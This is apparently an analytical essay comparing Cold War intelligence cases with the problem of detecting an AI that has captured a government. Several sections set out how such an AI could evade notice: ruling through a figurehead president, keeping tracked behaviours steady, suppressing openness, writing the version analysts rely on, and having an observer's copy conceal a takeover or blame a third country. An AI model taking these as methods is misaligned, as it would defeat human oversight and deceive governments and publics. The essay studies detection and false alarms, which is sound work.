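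In November 1990, the agencies gave rough probabilities for what would happen in the Soviet Union over the next year. They gave continued deterioration short of anarchy a close to even chance, and anarchy, military intervention and real progress a chance of one in five or less each. They thought a coup was the least likely form of military intervention, because the plotters would have to coordinate many units in secret, officers were politically divided, and the public might resist.

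Nine months later there was a coup. The probabilities may still have been right, since events with a one-in-five chance happen fairly often. The forecast identified some of the obstacles that the plotters would fail to overcome. But a reader who remembered only that a coup was the least likely form of intervention would have been poorly prepared for one.

### "The Soviet Cauldron"

On April 10, 1991, Gompert and Hewett, two members of the National Security Council staff, sent the CIA a secret request titled *The Gorbachev Succession* (1991). They asked what might trigger Gorbachev's removal, which indicators they should monitor and who the key people would be. They planned to share the answer only with Scowcroft and Gates.

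George Kolt, the director of the Office of Soviet Analysis, sent the council staff a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron" on April 25. He reported that Gorbachev's credibility had sunk to nearly zero and that the leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB were preparing for a broad use of force. They had called for tougher policies in speeches and articles and were moving officers with democratic sympathies out of key positions. A sensitive source had reported that the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, had ordered Soviet forces in Germany to form units of especially reliable troops. On March 28, about 50,000 troops had moved into Moscow without difficulty, which indicated that a command structure for such an operation existed.

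If hard-liners tried to restore a dictatorship, Kolt expected them to arrest or kill Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic. He also expected them to seize the media, ban gatherings and announce a committee of national salvation. He doubted that they would succeed even in the short term, because they could count on only a limited number of troops and an attack on Yeltsin would provoke resistance in other cities.

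On April 29, the CIA answered Gompert and Hewett's questions. It judged that the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, would be critical to any move against Gorbachev, and that Yazov, Vice President Gennady Yanayev and the interior minister, Boris Pugo, were likely to be willing accomplices. It thought the most likely trigger was fear that Gorbachev was about to share real power with the Soviet republics.

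All four men became ringleaders of the August coup, which began two days before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the republics more power. The National Security Archive suggests that this forecast may have been the most prescient CIA analysis from Gorbachev's years in power.

Leaders can still dismiss a correct forecast, as Betts warned. According to one account that Fischer cites, the National Security Council staff dismissed "The Soviet Cauldron" as biased in favor of Yeltsin, although they had asked for it.

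### The warning of August 17

The treaty became one of Berkowitz's gates. Once Gorbachev had set the signing for August 20, hard-liners knew that acting afterwards would be much harder. On Saturday, August 17, Gates brought President Bush his daily intelligence brief, in which the CIA warned that hard-liners were preparing an attempt to seize power. Bush asked whether the threat was serious, and Gates told him to take it seriously.

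The next day the plotters isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. On August 19 they announced that a committee had taken power. They failed to arrest Yeltsin, who rallied opposition in Moscow, and the coup collapsed two days later. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Bush and Gates broadly agree on what the brief said but disagree on whether it was an adequate warning. Gates thought it was, because the CIA had said in advance which conditions would make a coup likely and had then reported that they existed. Bush wrote in his memoirs that "we had no specific information on what might happen or when." In July he had heard rumors of a coup, but Gorbachev had dismissed them.

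Gates wanted to know whether a coup had become much more likely, while Bush wanted a fact he could act on, such as a name, a place or a time. Even Gorbachev did not have such a fact. Berkowitz points out that analysis could not have supplied it, because it had to come from the plotters.

Even an exact date for the coup might have made little difference, because Bush had already decided to keep working with Gorbachev. In September 1989 he signed a directive aimed at moderating the Soviet leadership's behavior, on the assumption that it would stay in place. In his diary on August 19, 1991, he wrote that the coup had vindicated this policy, since support for Yeltsin would have caused a worse crackdown. Better evidence would have mattered only if it had justified a different response, and Bush does not seem to have had one in mind.

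### The argument over the CIA's record

Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1991 that nobody should gloss over "the enormity of this failure" to forecast the scale of the Soviet crisis. He said he had never heard the CIA suggest that many Soviets recognized a growing, systemic economic problem. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan cited Turner's charge repeatedly over the next twelve years, including when he introduced a bill to abolish the agency in 1995. Berkowitz could not find any instance in those years of Moynihan quoting an intelligence document.

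Turner's own testimony as director, which MacEachin reprints in part, weakens his charge. In 1979 Turner told Congress that Soviet growth would inevitably continue to decline through most of the 1980s, and in 1980 he called the economic outlook bleak. But he was describing slower growth, which a government can survive for decades. His testimony shows that the CIA knew the economy was in trouble, but it doesn't show that the CIA foresaw the size of the political crisis.

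The CIA also overestimated Soviet economic growth. It put growth at nearly 2% a year in the early 1980s, but Berkowitz accepts that there was essentially none. The economist Anders Åslund argued that Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense if the CIA's figures were right. MacEachin replied that total output includes weapons and goods that nobody buys, so it can rise while food shortages get worse.

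In November 1991 a group of outside economists reviewed the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee. They found that most of its reports on Soviet growth had been accurate and timely, but criticized its comparisons with the American economy. In March 1989, for example, the CIA wrote that the Soviet economy had once reached almost 60% of the size of America's. The figure was an average of two calculations, one in rubles and one in dollars, that differed by more than 25 percentage points. In the same paper, the CIA said that the Soviet economy resembled that of a developing country in many ways.

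An observer can know that an economy is declining without knowing what its rulers think about it. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* describes a disagreement about when Soviet leaders recognized their economy's decline. William Wohlforth suggested that new ideas about policy began to reach them in 1982 and 1983. Mark Kramer objected that transcripts of their meetings were already full of apprehension in 1980. Scholars disagree about this even with access to the leadership's records, so foreign analysts at the time had little chance of being sure.

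Several of the CIA's defenders have ties to it. MacEachin was defending his own office, Berkowitz began his career at the agency, and the CIA published the histories by Fischer and Garthoff. Even so, their accounts include evidence that embarrasses the agency, such as MacEachin's 1988 testimony and the failed 1986 estimate.

As its defenders say, the CIA recognized the Soviet Union's economic decline early and warned clearly of a political crisis from 1989. But the critics are right that American intelligence misjudged Gorbachev's foreign policy for several years and had not seriously studied political transformation before he began it. Even MacEachin concedes that the agency did not forecast when or how the Soviet Union would break up.

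### What would be different about a captured state

Gorbachev showed several of the signs that might suggest AI control. He agreed to destroy the Soviet Union's SS-23 missiles without consulting the defense ministry, although the treaty he was negotiating did not require him to destroy them. At the White House in May 1990, he unexpectedly accepted that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which caused an uproar in his delegation. Valentin Falin, a senior party official, later said that Gorbachev had confided in nobody about Germany. Gorbachev's policies also hurt the party, the army and the arms industry at the same time.

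A human leader with unusual ideas made these decisions, but Kryuchkov wrongly concluded from them that Western intelligence services had recruited Gorbachev's reformers in the 1970s to destroy the Soviet Union from within. Abrupt, secretive policies that damage a country's ruling circle are therefore weaker evidence of AI control than they may appear.

If an AI had to complete a visible step before it could capture a state, analysts could still watch for that step. Suppose a government planned to retire its last manual missile-launch system on June 1, and an AI could not control the missiles before then. Foreign analysts would know when the danger would increase, as they did with the treaty signing scheduled for August 1991. But they would have to be right that the AI needed this step, and the AI might make its most important gains inside ministries, where outsiders could not see them.

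The greatest difference is that Western analysts knew what kind of actor they were watching. They had studied Soviet politicians for decades and knew that party leaders had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In April 1991 they could reason that Mikhail Moiseyev, the 52-year-old chief of the general staff, might make a deal with the reformers to save his career. They also knew some hard-liners feared for their lives after Romanians executed their dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Analysts watching for AI control would have no such history to help them guess what an AI was trying to achieve or avoid.

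The Soviet Union was also becoming more open. By April 1991 it had about 800 new independent newspapers, along with opinion polls, contested elections and striking miners who stated their demands in public. Kryuchkov and Yazov revealed to former president Richard Nixon, during his visit, that they lacked confidence in Gorbachev. An AI that had captured a state would have good reason to prevent such openness.

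The plotters of 1991 needed soldiers to obey them, which is one reason Kolt doubted they would succeed. An AI that controlled weapons and communications directly might need far fewer people. Foreign governments also learned of the coup within hours because the plotters announced on television that they had taken power, which an AI would not need to do.

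## How long closed regimes have hidden changes at the top

The Soviet coup plotters of August 1991 announced their takeover on television, but other closed regimes have kept silent for hours or months after a leader died or fell. Foreigners then had to infer what had happened from clues such as the music on the radio or who was missing from a parade. These cases are the closest we have to a measurement of how quickly outsiders notice that a supposed leader is no longer in charge.

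### Reading the line-up

Kremlinology is the practice of inferring who holds power in a secretive government from small details it makes public. It began with the Soviet Union and spread to the study of China and North Korea. Analysts compare the row of leaders at this year's parade with last year's and note who has moved closer to the center. They check the order in which newspapers name officials, since closed regimes often list them by rank. They also look for changes in official wording, such as a title or a phrase of praise that has stopped appearing.

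Soviet leaders arrested their colleague Lavrenti Beria, who ran the security police, on June 26, 1953, but did not announce it until July 10. Later that June, the party newspaper *Pravda* named the leaders who had attended an opera in Moscow and left Beria out.

Such details can be informative because the regime's own officials rely on them. People who compete for rank need others to see that they have it, and thousands of subordinates need to know whose orders to obey and whose protection is worth having. An editor who printed the names in the wrong order could get into serious trouble. So the regime can't easily hide the ranking from foreigners without confusing its own staff.

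The ranking shows who is in favor, but often not why. *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (Miller, 2024) describes how the agency's China analysts worked with almost no secret sources. One of them, Gail Solin, considered an official's closeness to Mao at public appearances the only reliable indicator of standing, but warned that in the wrong hands it could produce "highly sensational conclusions". Absences are just as easy to misread. In January 1948, according to Garthoff, CIA analysts noticed that Stalin had missed some public events and suggested that the regime might be preparing the country for his retirement, but he ruled until he died in 1953.

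### Andropov's last six months

Yuri Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982 after 15 years as head of the KGB. On August 18, 1983 he met nine American senators and never appeared in public again. When he missed the November parade in Red Square, officials said he had a cold. A medical report published after his death revealed that he had been on kidney dialysis for a year.

The government continued to act in Andropov's name. In September it issued a statement attacking American foreign policy, and in November it issued another explaining why Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in Geneva. By the end of January the party had replaced 32 regional party chiefs and 22 members of the Council of Ministers, in its largest reshuffle since 1964. Officials insisted that Andropov was making the decisions. Foreigners heard that he was running the Politburo, the party's ruling committee,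 from his country house, but they couldn't tell how many of the decisions were really his.

Soviet leader Yuri Andropov died at 4:50 p.m. Moscow time on February 9, 1984. That night Dusko Doder, the Moscow bureau chief of *The Washington Post*, noticed that state radio had replaced a jazz program with somber classical music. Lights were also burning unusually late at the Defense Ministry and the KGB. Broadcasts had changed similarly the night before the regime announced the death of Andropov's predecessor, Leonid Brezhnev. Doder compared notes with Slavko Stanic, a correspondent for the Yugoslav news agency Tanjug, and they concluded that Andropov was dead. According to the obituary quoted in Mediaite's *A Cold War Journalist*, Doder's story reached Washington at 7 p.m. local time. This was about ten hours after the death and eleven hours before the Soviet announcement.

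The *Post* put the story on its front page and asked Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, what he knew. *Whispers From Shadows* (Reljic, 1993) reports that he made inquiries and replied that nothing had happened. American diplomats in Moscow joked that Doder had been "on pot". The *Post* moved the story to page 27 in later editions, and Tanjug did not publish the news.

The officials had some reason for doubt. The Associated Press' *Soviet TV Changes Programming* (1984) shows that its Moscow staff thought television was normal until at least midnight, with coverage of the Winter Olympics. Correspondents who drove past the Kremlin and the Defense Ministry in the morning saw nothing unusual. Even if someone had died, it might have been the 75-year-old defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, who had just canceled a trip to India. Time's *End of a Shadow Regime* adds that while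 the State Department's Soviet desk was monitoring the music from Moscow, the Soviet ambassador was mingling with guests two floors above, apparently unconcerned.

The music and the lights were good evidence that a senior leader had died but did not show which one. Andropov was the most likely because of his long absence. The embassy had no direct information that anyone had died, and its staff noted that the music was not funeral dirges.

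The Soviet news agency announced Andropov's death at 2:20 p.m. on February 10, a few minutes after the French foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, had told a meeting in Brussels. Inderfurth (1984), in *USSR/Andropov Death*, an ABC News report, said that American officials learned of it only from the announcement. But the White House spokesman told the Associated Press that the embassy and other sources had reported overnight that the rumors might have some truth to them.

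An observer who correctly infers a secret can easily be suspected of having been told it, as Doder later was. In late 1992 *Time* magazine alleged that the KGB had recruited him, and the former American ambassador told the magazine that he must have had a source close to Andropov. *Time* apologized in 1996 and paid him more than $250,000.

### The disappearance of Lin Biao

Lin Biao headed China's armed forces, and the 1969 party constitution named him Mao's successor. The CIA's *The Purge of Lin Piao's "Conspiratorial Clique"* (1972) lists hints that he was losing favor. In conversations with the American journalist Edgar Snow in late 1970, Mao said strikingly little about him. Lin also failed to get his own men into key military posts in Beijing. The CIA had noticed some of these hints at the time but had not fully understood them.

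Lin Biao made his last public appearance in early June 1971. At about 3 a.m. on September 13, a plane carrying him, his wife and his son toward the Soviet Union crashed in Mongolia. The party later said he had fled after a failed plot against Mao. China grounded its aircraft. On September 24, it announced that the October 1 National Day parade was cancelled, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shock waves from Lin Biao plane crash still echo*. The public had expected to see Mao and Lin together at the parade, above Tiananmen Square.

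Foreigners could therefore tell within two weeks that something was badly wrong, but either Mao's death or Lin's could have explained the canceled parade. They could not tell from the wreckage who had died either. China called the plane an ordinary civil airliner, although the Mongolians had found military documents at the site. In October, French officials told British diplomats that, according to a Russian account, the dead had all been young, which did not fit Lin, who was 63.

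The party also deceived its own officials, telling them at first that the missing leaders were preparing for a Soviet attack. It did not start briefing Chinese audiences on the purge until October. In early July 1972, Chinese officials were still denying to foreigners that Lin was dead. China's embassy in Algiers publicly confirmed his death later that month.

By then the CIA had pieced together most of the story, but it still could not rule out that Mao's forces had captured Lin at a seaside resort and executed him. Its reconstruction also accepted most of the party's case against Lin, so the best foreign account of the struggle relied heavily on the winner's version. An AI that defeated its opponents inside a government could likewise write the version that foreign analysts had to rely on.

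Counting absences was also an unreliable way to tell who else had fallen. The CIA's *Missing Chinese Military Leaders* (August 1972) put the number of missing commanders at about 200. Several people on the agency's earlier list had just reappeared at the Army Day celebrations, while about as many others were unexpectedly absent.

### The death of Kim Jong-il

Kim Jong-il, the leader of North Korea, died at 8:30 a.m. on Saturday, December 17, 2011, reportedly on a train. State television announced his death at noon on Monday. A *New York Times* article republished by Today describes how little his enemies noticed in the meantime. South Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, flew to Tokyo to meet the Japanese prime minister and returned home to a birthday party. On Monday morning, North Korean media promised a "special announcement" at noon. Officials in Seoul gave the notice little importance,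 although the last one like it, in 1994, had preceded news of the death of Kim's father, Kim Il-sung.

Washington first learned of Kim Jong Il's death from a unit that monitors foreign media, according to The Jerusalem Post. China may have known within hours of the death, according to a report cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *South Korea In Furor Over Intelligence Vacuum On Kim Jong il's Death* (2011). If so, an ally with access to the regime learned more than its enemies did with spy planes, satellites and listening posts.

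South Korean intelligence officers interviewed thousands of North Korean defectors a year, but few had been near the small circle that kept the regime's secrets. A former CIA official told the *Times* that even midlevel informants often did not know what was happening inside that circle.

Kim had already chosen his son as his successor, so his death did not set off a visible emergency as Lin's had. A Pentagon spokesman said afterwards that there had been no unusual troop movements, which suggested a smooth transition. That calm had also given foreign intelligence services little to detect.

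State newspapers revealed nothing either. The Asan Forum's *Kim Jong-un's Recent Absence*, an analysis of North Korean media, found that the day after Kim Jong-il died, the party daily was still reporting foreign praise for his leadership in the present tense. On the day of Kim Il-sung's death in 1994, the daily had printed two foreign leaders' letters to him.

### The absence of Kim Jong Un

In April 2020 outsiders wrongly suspected a change at the top in North Korea. Kim Jong Un chaired a party meeting on April 11, then missed the annual visit to his grandfather's mausoleum on April 15 for the first time since he took power. Daily NK, a website based in Seoul, reported that he was recovering from a heart procedure. The Diplomat's *Kim Jong Un's Quiet April* (2020) noted that this report rested on a single source, yet became one of the world's top headlines almost overnight.

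On April 21 CNN reported that the United States was monitoring intelligence that Kim was in "grave danger". Two days later a former South Korean presidential aide, citing a Chinese official, said that Kim was in a coma and "virtually dead", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Kim Jong-un's health rumours, COVID-19 in North Korea*. Some outlets reported that he had died.

On May 2 state media reported that Kim had visited a new fertilizer factory. South Korea's spy agency concluded that he had not had heart surgery and had been working normally, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-un reduced public activities because of coronavirus*. South Korea's government, which had missed a real death in 2011, had correctly denied the rumor that Kim had died from the start, as VOA (2020) reported.

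Foreigners might have been more cautious if they had compared the regime's behavior with what it did on similar occasions in the past, a method called baselining. The Asan Forum counted 1,114 public appearances by Kim between January 2012 and May 2, 2020. He had disappeared for at least 16 days on 14 occasions and returned each time. Eleven of these absences fell after the start of February 2018, or roughly one every ten weeks. An absence of 20 days was therefore weak evidence that he had died, even though 88% of his appearances came within five days of the one before.

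During the absence, some observers inferred that Kim Jong Un was governing normally because state media kept reporting letters sent in his name. Comparison with earlier absences also undermined this inference. The number of letters had been informative to some extent in 2008, when Kim Jong-il disappeared for 51 days after an apparent stroke. State media reported five letters and messages of thanks from him in that period, compared with 11 in the same weeks of 2007 and 16 in 2009. But when Kim Jong Un was away for 40 days in 2014, reportedly for ankle surgery, they reported 12, compared with 11 the year before. His illness may have been less serious than his father's, or the propagandists may have learned to keep the number steady.

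### What the delays measure

The table gives the delay between each event and its official disclosure. For Kim Jong Un, it gives the time between CNN's report and the news that he had reappeared.

| Case | Event | Official disclosure | Delay | Who judged correctly before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andropov | Died February 9, 1984 | February 10, 1984 | 21.5 hours | Doder and Stanic |
| Lin Biao | Died September 13, 1971 | Late July 1972 | About 10.5 months | The CIA, by July 1972 |
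| Kim Jong-il | Died December 17, 2011 | December 19, 2011 | 51.5 hours | Possibly China |
| Kim Jong Un | No death; false reports from April 21, 2020 | May 2, 2020 | 11 days | South Korea's government |

The Soviet and North Korean regimes announced the deaths of Andropov and Kim Jong-il quickly because they had a funeral to hold and a successor to present. China faced no such deadline after Lin's death and kept it from the world for most of a year. These delays may also make concealment look harder than it is, since historians can only measure how long a secret was kept if it eventually came out.

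The 21.5-hour delay in announcing Andropov's death also leaves out the almost six months before it, when foreigners could not establish whether the sick man was governing the Soviet Union. Americans had been similarly uncertain about Woodrow Wilson. Those six months are the better comparison for a state that might be under AI control, because foreign governments would need to find out who was making the decisions, not whether the leader was alive.

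### If the leader stayed in place

If an AI gained control of a state whose president stayed healthy, kept her office and attended every parade, analysts would have no absence to investigate, and the AI would not need to fabricate video of her.

The president's ministers might continue to compete for rank. Kremlinologists could correctly conclude that the interior minister had overtaken the foreign minister without knowing whether either minister or the president still decided anything. The AI would not need an official rank, since it could send each official orders in the president's name. It would even have a reason to protect her prestige, because officials would obey those orders only if they thought she was in charge.

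The signs of an emergency might also be missing. The late lights in Moscow and the grounded aircraft in China were reactions to sudden events, and an AI that gained control over several years might never cause one. The most likely exception would be a failed attempt to shut it down. Several commanders might vanish in one week, a ceremony might be canceled, and the government might close its airspace without explanation. Foreign analysts would recognize a purge, as they did in 1971, but the AI could have state media blame a plot by generals, and the analysts might need months to find out what the generals had been trying to do.

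Baselining would hold up better, because it can reveal a change in a government's behavior before anyone knows the cause. Analysts could record how long each ministry takes to answer a diplomatic note, or which officials the president takes with her on visits. But a slow takeover could change what counts as normal. Kim Jong Un had only three absences of 16 days or more in his first six years in power, and by 2020 such absences were routine. So analysts would need to compare a government's behavior with its record from before it adopted AI, as well as with the previous year. An AI that knew which habits foreigners were tracking could also keep those habits steady, as North Korea may have done with Kim's letters.

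In each of the four cases, somebody in the inner circle knew the truth and could have revealed it. The officials around Kim Jong-il knew that he was dead, and an informant among them could have told Seoul on the first day. In a state under AI control, the inner circle might not know, so even a spy in the cabinet could report that nothing had changed.

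## False alarms and false accusations

The rumor that Kim Jong Un was dying lasted less than two weeks and did little harm, because no government acted on it. A false alarm about AI control could be far more dangerous, since a government that believed it might impose sanctions or even attack. Searching for signs of AI control could itself cause a false alarm. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union searched for signs that the West was planning a nuclear attack and found some, even though no attack was planned.

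### Operation RYAN

Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) traces the accompanying collection program, called RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB received money for 300 new posts to run it, according to East German secret police notes that the National Security Archive (2014) describes.

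Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. The United States was planning new and more accurate missiles, and in late 1983 NATO began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning of an attack. But the Soviet bloc overestimated the Pershing II's range at 2,500 kilometers. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow. These figures come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that became public in 2015.

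The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* quotes a Soviet official who said in August 1984 that the KGB's RYAN warning program needed many indicators because NATO could start a war in many different ways. He told his East German colleagues that the KGB was still refining them. In London, KGB officers had orders to learn the routines of British officials and report anything unusual. According to the Nuclear Museum, they also watched for changes in the number of lit windows at night and in the price of donated blood, although British donors were not paid.

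Lit windows can be informative, as they were on the night Yuri Andropov died. The reporter who noticed them was free to conclude that nothing had happened, but KGB officers looking for signs of an attack had less freedom because Moscow wanted them to find some. Oleg Gordievsky, who served with the KGB in London while secretly working for Britain, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, and he recalled the London operation as farcical at times. They reported signs anyway, and their reports alarmed Moscow into asking for more.

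A long list of indicators will produce alarming reports even in peacetime. Suppose an office watches 20 signs, each of which has a 10% chance of appearing in any month for ordinary reasons. On average, two will appear each month, and three or more will appear in about one month out of three. If officers report the signs they find but not those they looked for and did not find, headquarters will see only the alarming evidence. If they would send the same report whether or not they thought war was near, the report's likelihood ratio is about 1.

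The United States unintentionally supplied some of the signs itself. The FBI told the advisory board that American agencies had given their double agents material to pass to the Soviets, some of which could have suggested plans for a preemptive attack.

### The computer model

The KGB also had a computer model that measured the balance of power between the two countries. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the model came into use in 1979 and contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo received a report each month.

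The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 for its combined economic, military and political power. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 safe for their country but wanted a margin that would bring it to 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. American intelligence heard that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the scores.

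The score measured Soviet weakness, not American intentions. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. Because the model included Soviet currency reserves and the labor pool, a bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the score closer to 40 without any change in American plans.

An index of how heavily a rival state relies on AI could also cause a false alarm. The score would rise whenever one of the rival's ministries bought more AI software. If the designers had assumed that heavy reliance leads to capture, a government could mistake a high score for confirmation of a takeover, when it would show only that the rival used a lot of AI.

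### Able Archer 83

NATO held its annual Able Archer exercise, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, from November 7 to 11, 1983. In that year's scenario, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then an all-out attack. As part of the exercise, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

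Tensions were high that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and Moscow asked its intelligence officers in Western countries to report any unusual military activity. Gordievsky remembered seeing telegrams on November 8 or 9 that suggested Moscow feared a countdown to nuclear war had begun.

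Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the American air force in Europe, knew that Soviet aircraft had gone on alert but recommended against putting American forces on alert too. The United States did not learn the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise. The advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him the Soviets might be afraid.

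Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* argues that Moscow thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, concludes from Eastern European archives that Soviet-bloc officials watched it calmly and that RYAN was far from operational. He cites a list of attack indicators from East German files that dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise.

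The case for a near-war depends mostly on Gordievsky, whose story Miles traces through four publications. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out of the KGB links RYAN to Able Archer, and Soviet leaders' memoirs do not mention the exercise. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign operations at the time, considered the airliner incident the most dangerous moment of the decade. In July 1981, Andropov had told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

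Miles has the better evidence about the exercise itself, although the KGB's archives remain closed. Even the advisory board wrote that the depth of Soviet concern about Able Archer was hard to gauge. The evidence that Soviet leaders generally feared American superiority is stronger, because that fear appears in secret speeches, orders to intelligence officers and expensive military preparations. They could have feared an American first strike someday without believing that Able Archer was one.

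### What Washington missed

American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May 1984, six months after the exercise, the intelligence agencies issued their first joint estimate on whether the Soviet Union feared an American attack. They admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, but they "strongly" believed that those leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and they described Soviet talk of war as propaganda. They repeated this judgment in August in almost the same words.

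Analysts argued, among other things, that only certain air units had gone on alert, so Moscow could not really have expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the analysts had assumed a unit was not on alert when they had no information about it. The analysts had also attributed each unusual Soviet action to a separate, ordinary purpose, which made the pattern easy to dismiss.

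CIA director William Casey took the signs more seriously. In June 1984 he sent President Reagan a list of them and argued that those that required real sacrifices deserved more weight than political bluster. The Soviet army had stopped helping with the harvest, factories had switched from tractors to tanks, and soldiers had to serve longer. A government that isn't afraid can still make angry speeches, but it has less reason to put its own harvest at risk.

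Reagan called the events on the list "really scary". In March he had asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders feared the United States or were just making propaganda. The National Security Archive concludes from the declassified record that the answer was "both". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe the fear was real because he knew the idea of an American attack was preposterous.

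Soviet intelligence had treated an exercise as a possible attack, and American intelligence had assumed the Soviets were pretending to be afraid when their fear was real. Each side judged the other by itself. The Soviet army, for example, had used exercises as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, so its officers could easily imagine NATO doing the same.

A suspicion of AI control could cause a similar misunderstanding. Leaders who knew they were in charge would find the accusation absurd and might assume that their accusers did not believe it either. They might then interpret their accusers' precautions as preparations for war and keep foreigners out of their data centers, which would increase the suspicion.

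### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and American inspectors then found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

Analysts had good reason to expect deception, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. But the expectation became impossible to disprove, because finding no weapons suggested that Iraq was good at hiding them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had dismissed contrary evidence as the result of Iraqi deception.

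Finding nothing can count against a government only if an innocent one would probably have left something to find. This was partly true of Iraq, which had secretly destroyed weapons and could not produce complete records of their destruction. But the empty sites that inspectors visited did not count against Iraq, because an innocent Iraq would have had them too. Dahl's warning about theories that no evidence could refute also applies to analysts looking for AI control, because they would expect deception as well.

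### The Chinese ship

Intelligence services now use AI to read and write reports, which creates a new source of false alarms. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed one case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

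CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that an analyst at a special operations command wrote a report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified cargo. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and its error, and called off the operation.

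According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship. The chatbot used classified and public information and wrongly identified the cargo as intended for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the report into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command.

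CNN's account came from four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that the command responsible for the region did not immediately comment. One source said the intelligence report had "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since China might only have protested a boarding. But the sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in targeting. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that officials said different parts of the government used different tools and safety standards.

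Gordievsky and his colleagues knew that their reports were weak, even if Moscow did not. In the ship case, the analyst apparently believed the chatbot, and the commanders saw a report that looked like any other. AI can also search far faster than 300 KGB officers could. If a government asked a model to search a million documents for signs that an AI controlled its rival, the model would almost certainly find some and could summarize them convincingly.

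Using AI to check AI helps less if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers would each wrongly approve a false report 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same model and it makes the same errors each time, both will approve it close to 20% of the time. Three agencies that reached the same conclusion using the same model might therefore provide little more evidence than one agency would.

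If the suspected state and its observers used copies of the same misaligned system, the observers' copy might have a reason to conceal the takeover, or to accuse a third country to draw attention away from it. An analyst who saw only that copy's summaries would have trouble telling such deception from an ordinary error.

### Accusation as a weapon

Some accusations would be deliberate lies. A government that wanted to attack a rival or avoid negotiating with it could claim that an AI controlled the country. It could then argue that treaties no longer applied because no human there could honor them, and describe an invasion as a rescue of the rival's people.

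The Soviet Union used a similar argument against Finland in 1939. On November 26 it claimed that Finnish artillery had killed four Soviet soldiers near the village of Mainila. Most historians think the Soviets staged or invented the attack. Finland denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, but Soviet troops invaded on November 30. Moscow then set up a government of Finnish communists in a captured border town and signed a treaty with it. When the League of Nations took up the invasion, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, replied that his country was at peace with Finland and refused to talk to the real government in Helsinki.

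Moscow dropped the pretense when the war went badly for the Soviet army. By the end of January 1940 it was willing to deal with Helsinki, and the two governments made peace in March. A government that had claimed its rival was under AI control might likewise resume talks once the fighting became too damaging to continue.

An accusation of AI control would be harder to refute than the Soviet claim in 1939 that Finland had shelled Mainila. A president could deny the accusation on television, but her accusers would answer that the AI had written her speech. Exiles might use the same charge to win foreign support against their government, and companies might use it to get a competitor's products banned. A state that really was under AI control could accuse its rivals first, so that a later, true accusation against it would look like retaliation.

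Casey's argument about costly signs would help outsiders judge an accuser's sincerity. A government that believed a misaligned AI ran its neighbor would have reason to cut network links with it, stop buying its software and check its own systems for the same flaw. If it kept its ministries on the neighbor's software while preparing to invade, it probably did not believe its own accusation. A sincere accuser could still be wrong, and the KGB's leaders may have been an example.

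Like honest false alarms, repeated false accusations would also make a true one harder to believe.

### Planted evidence

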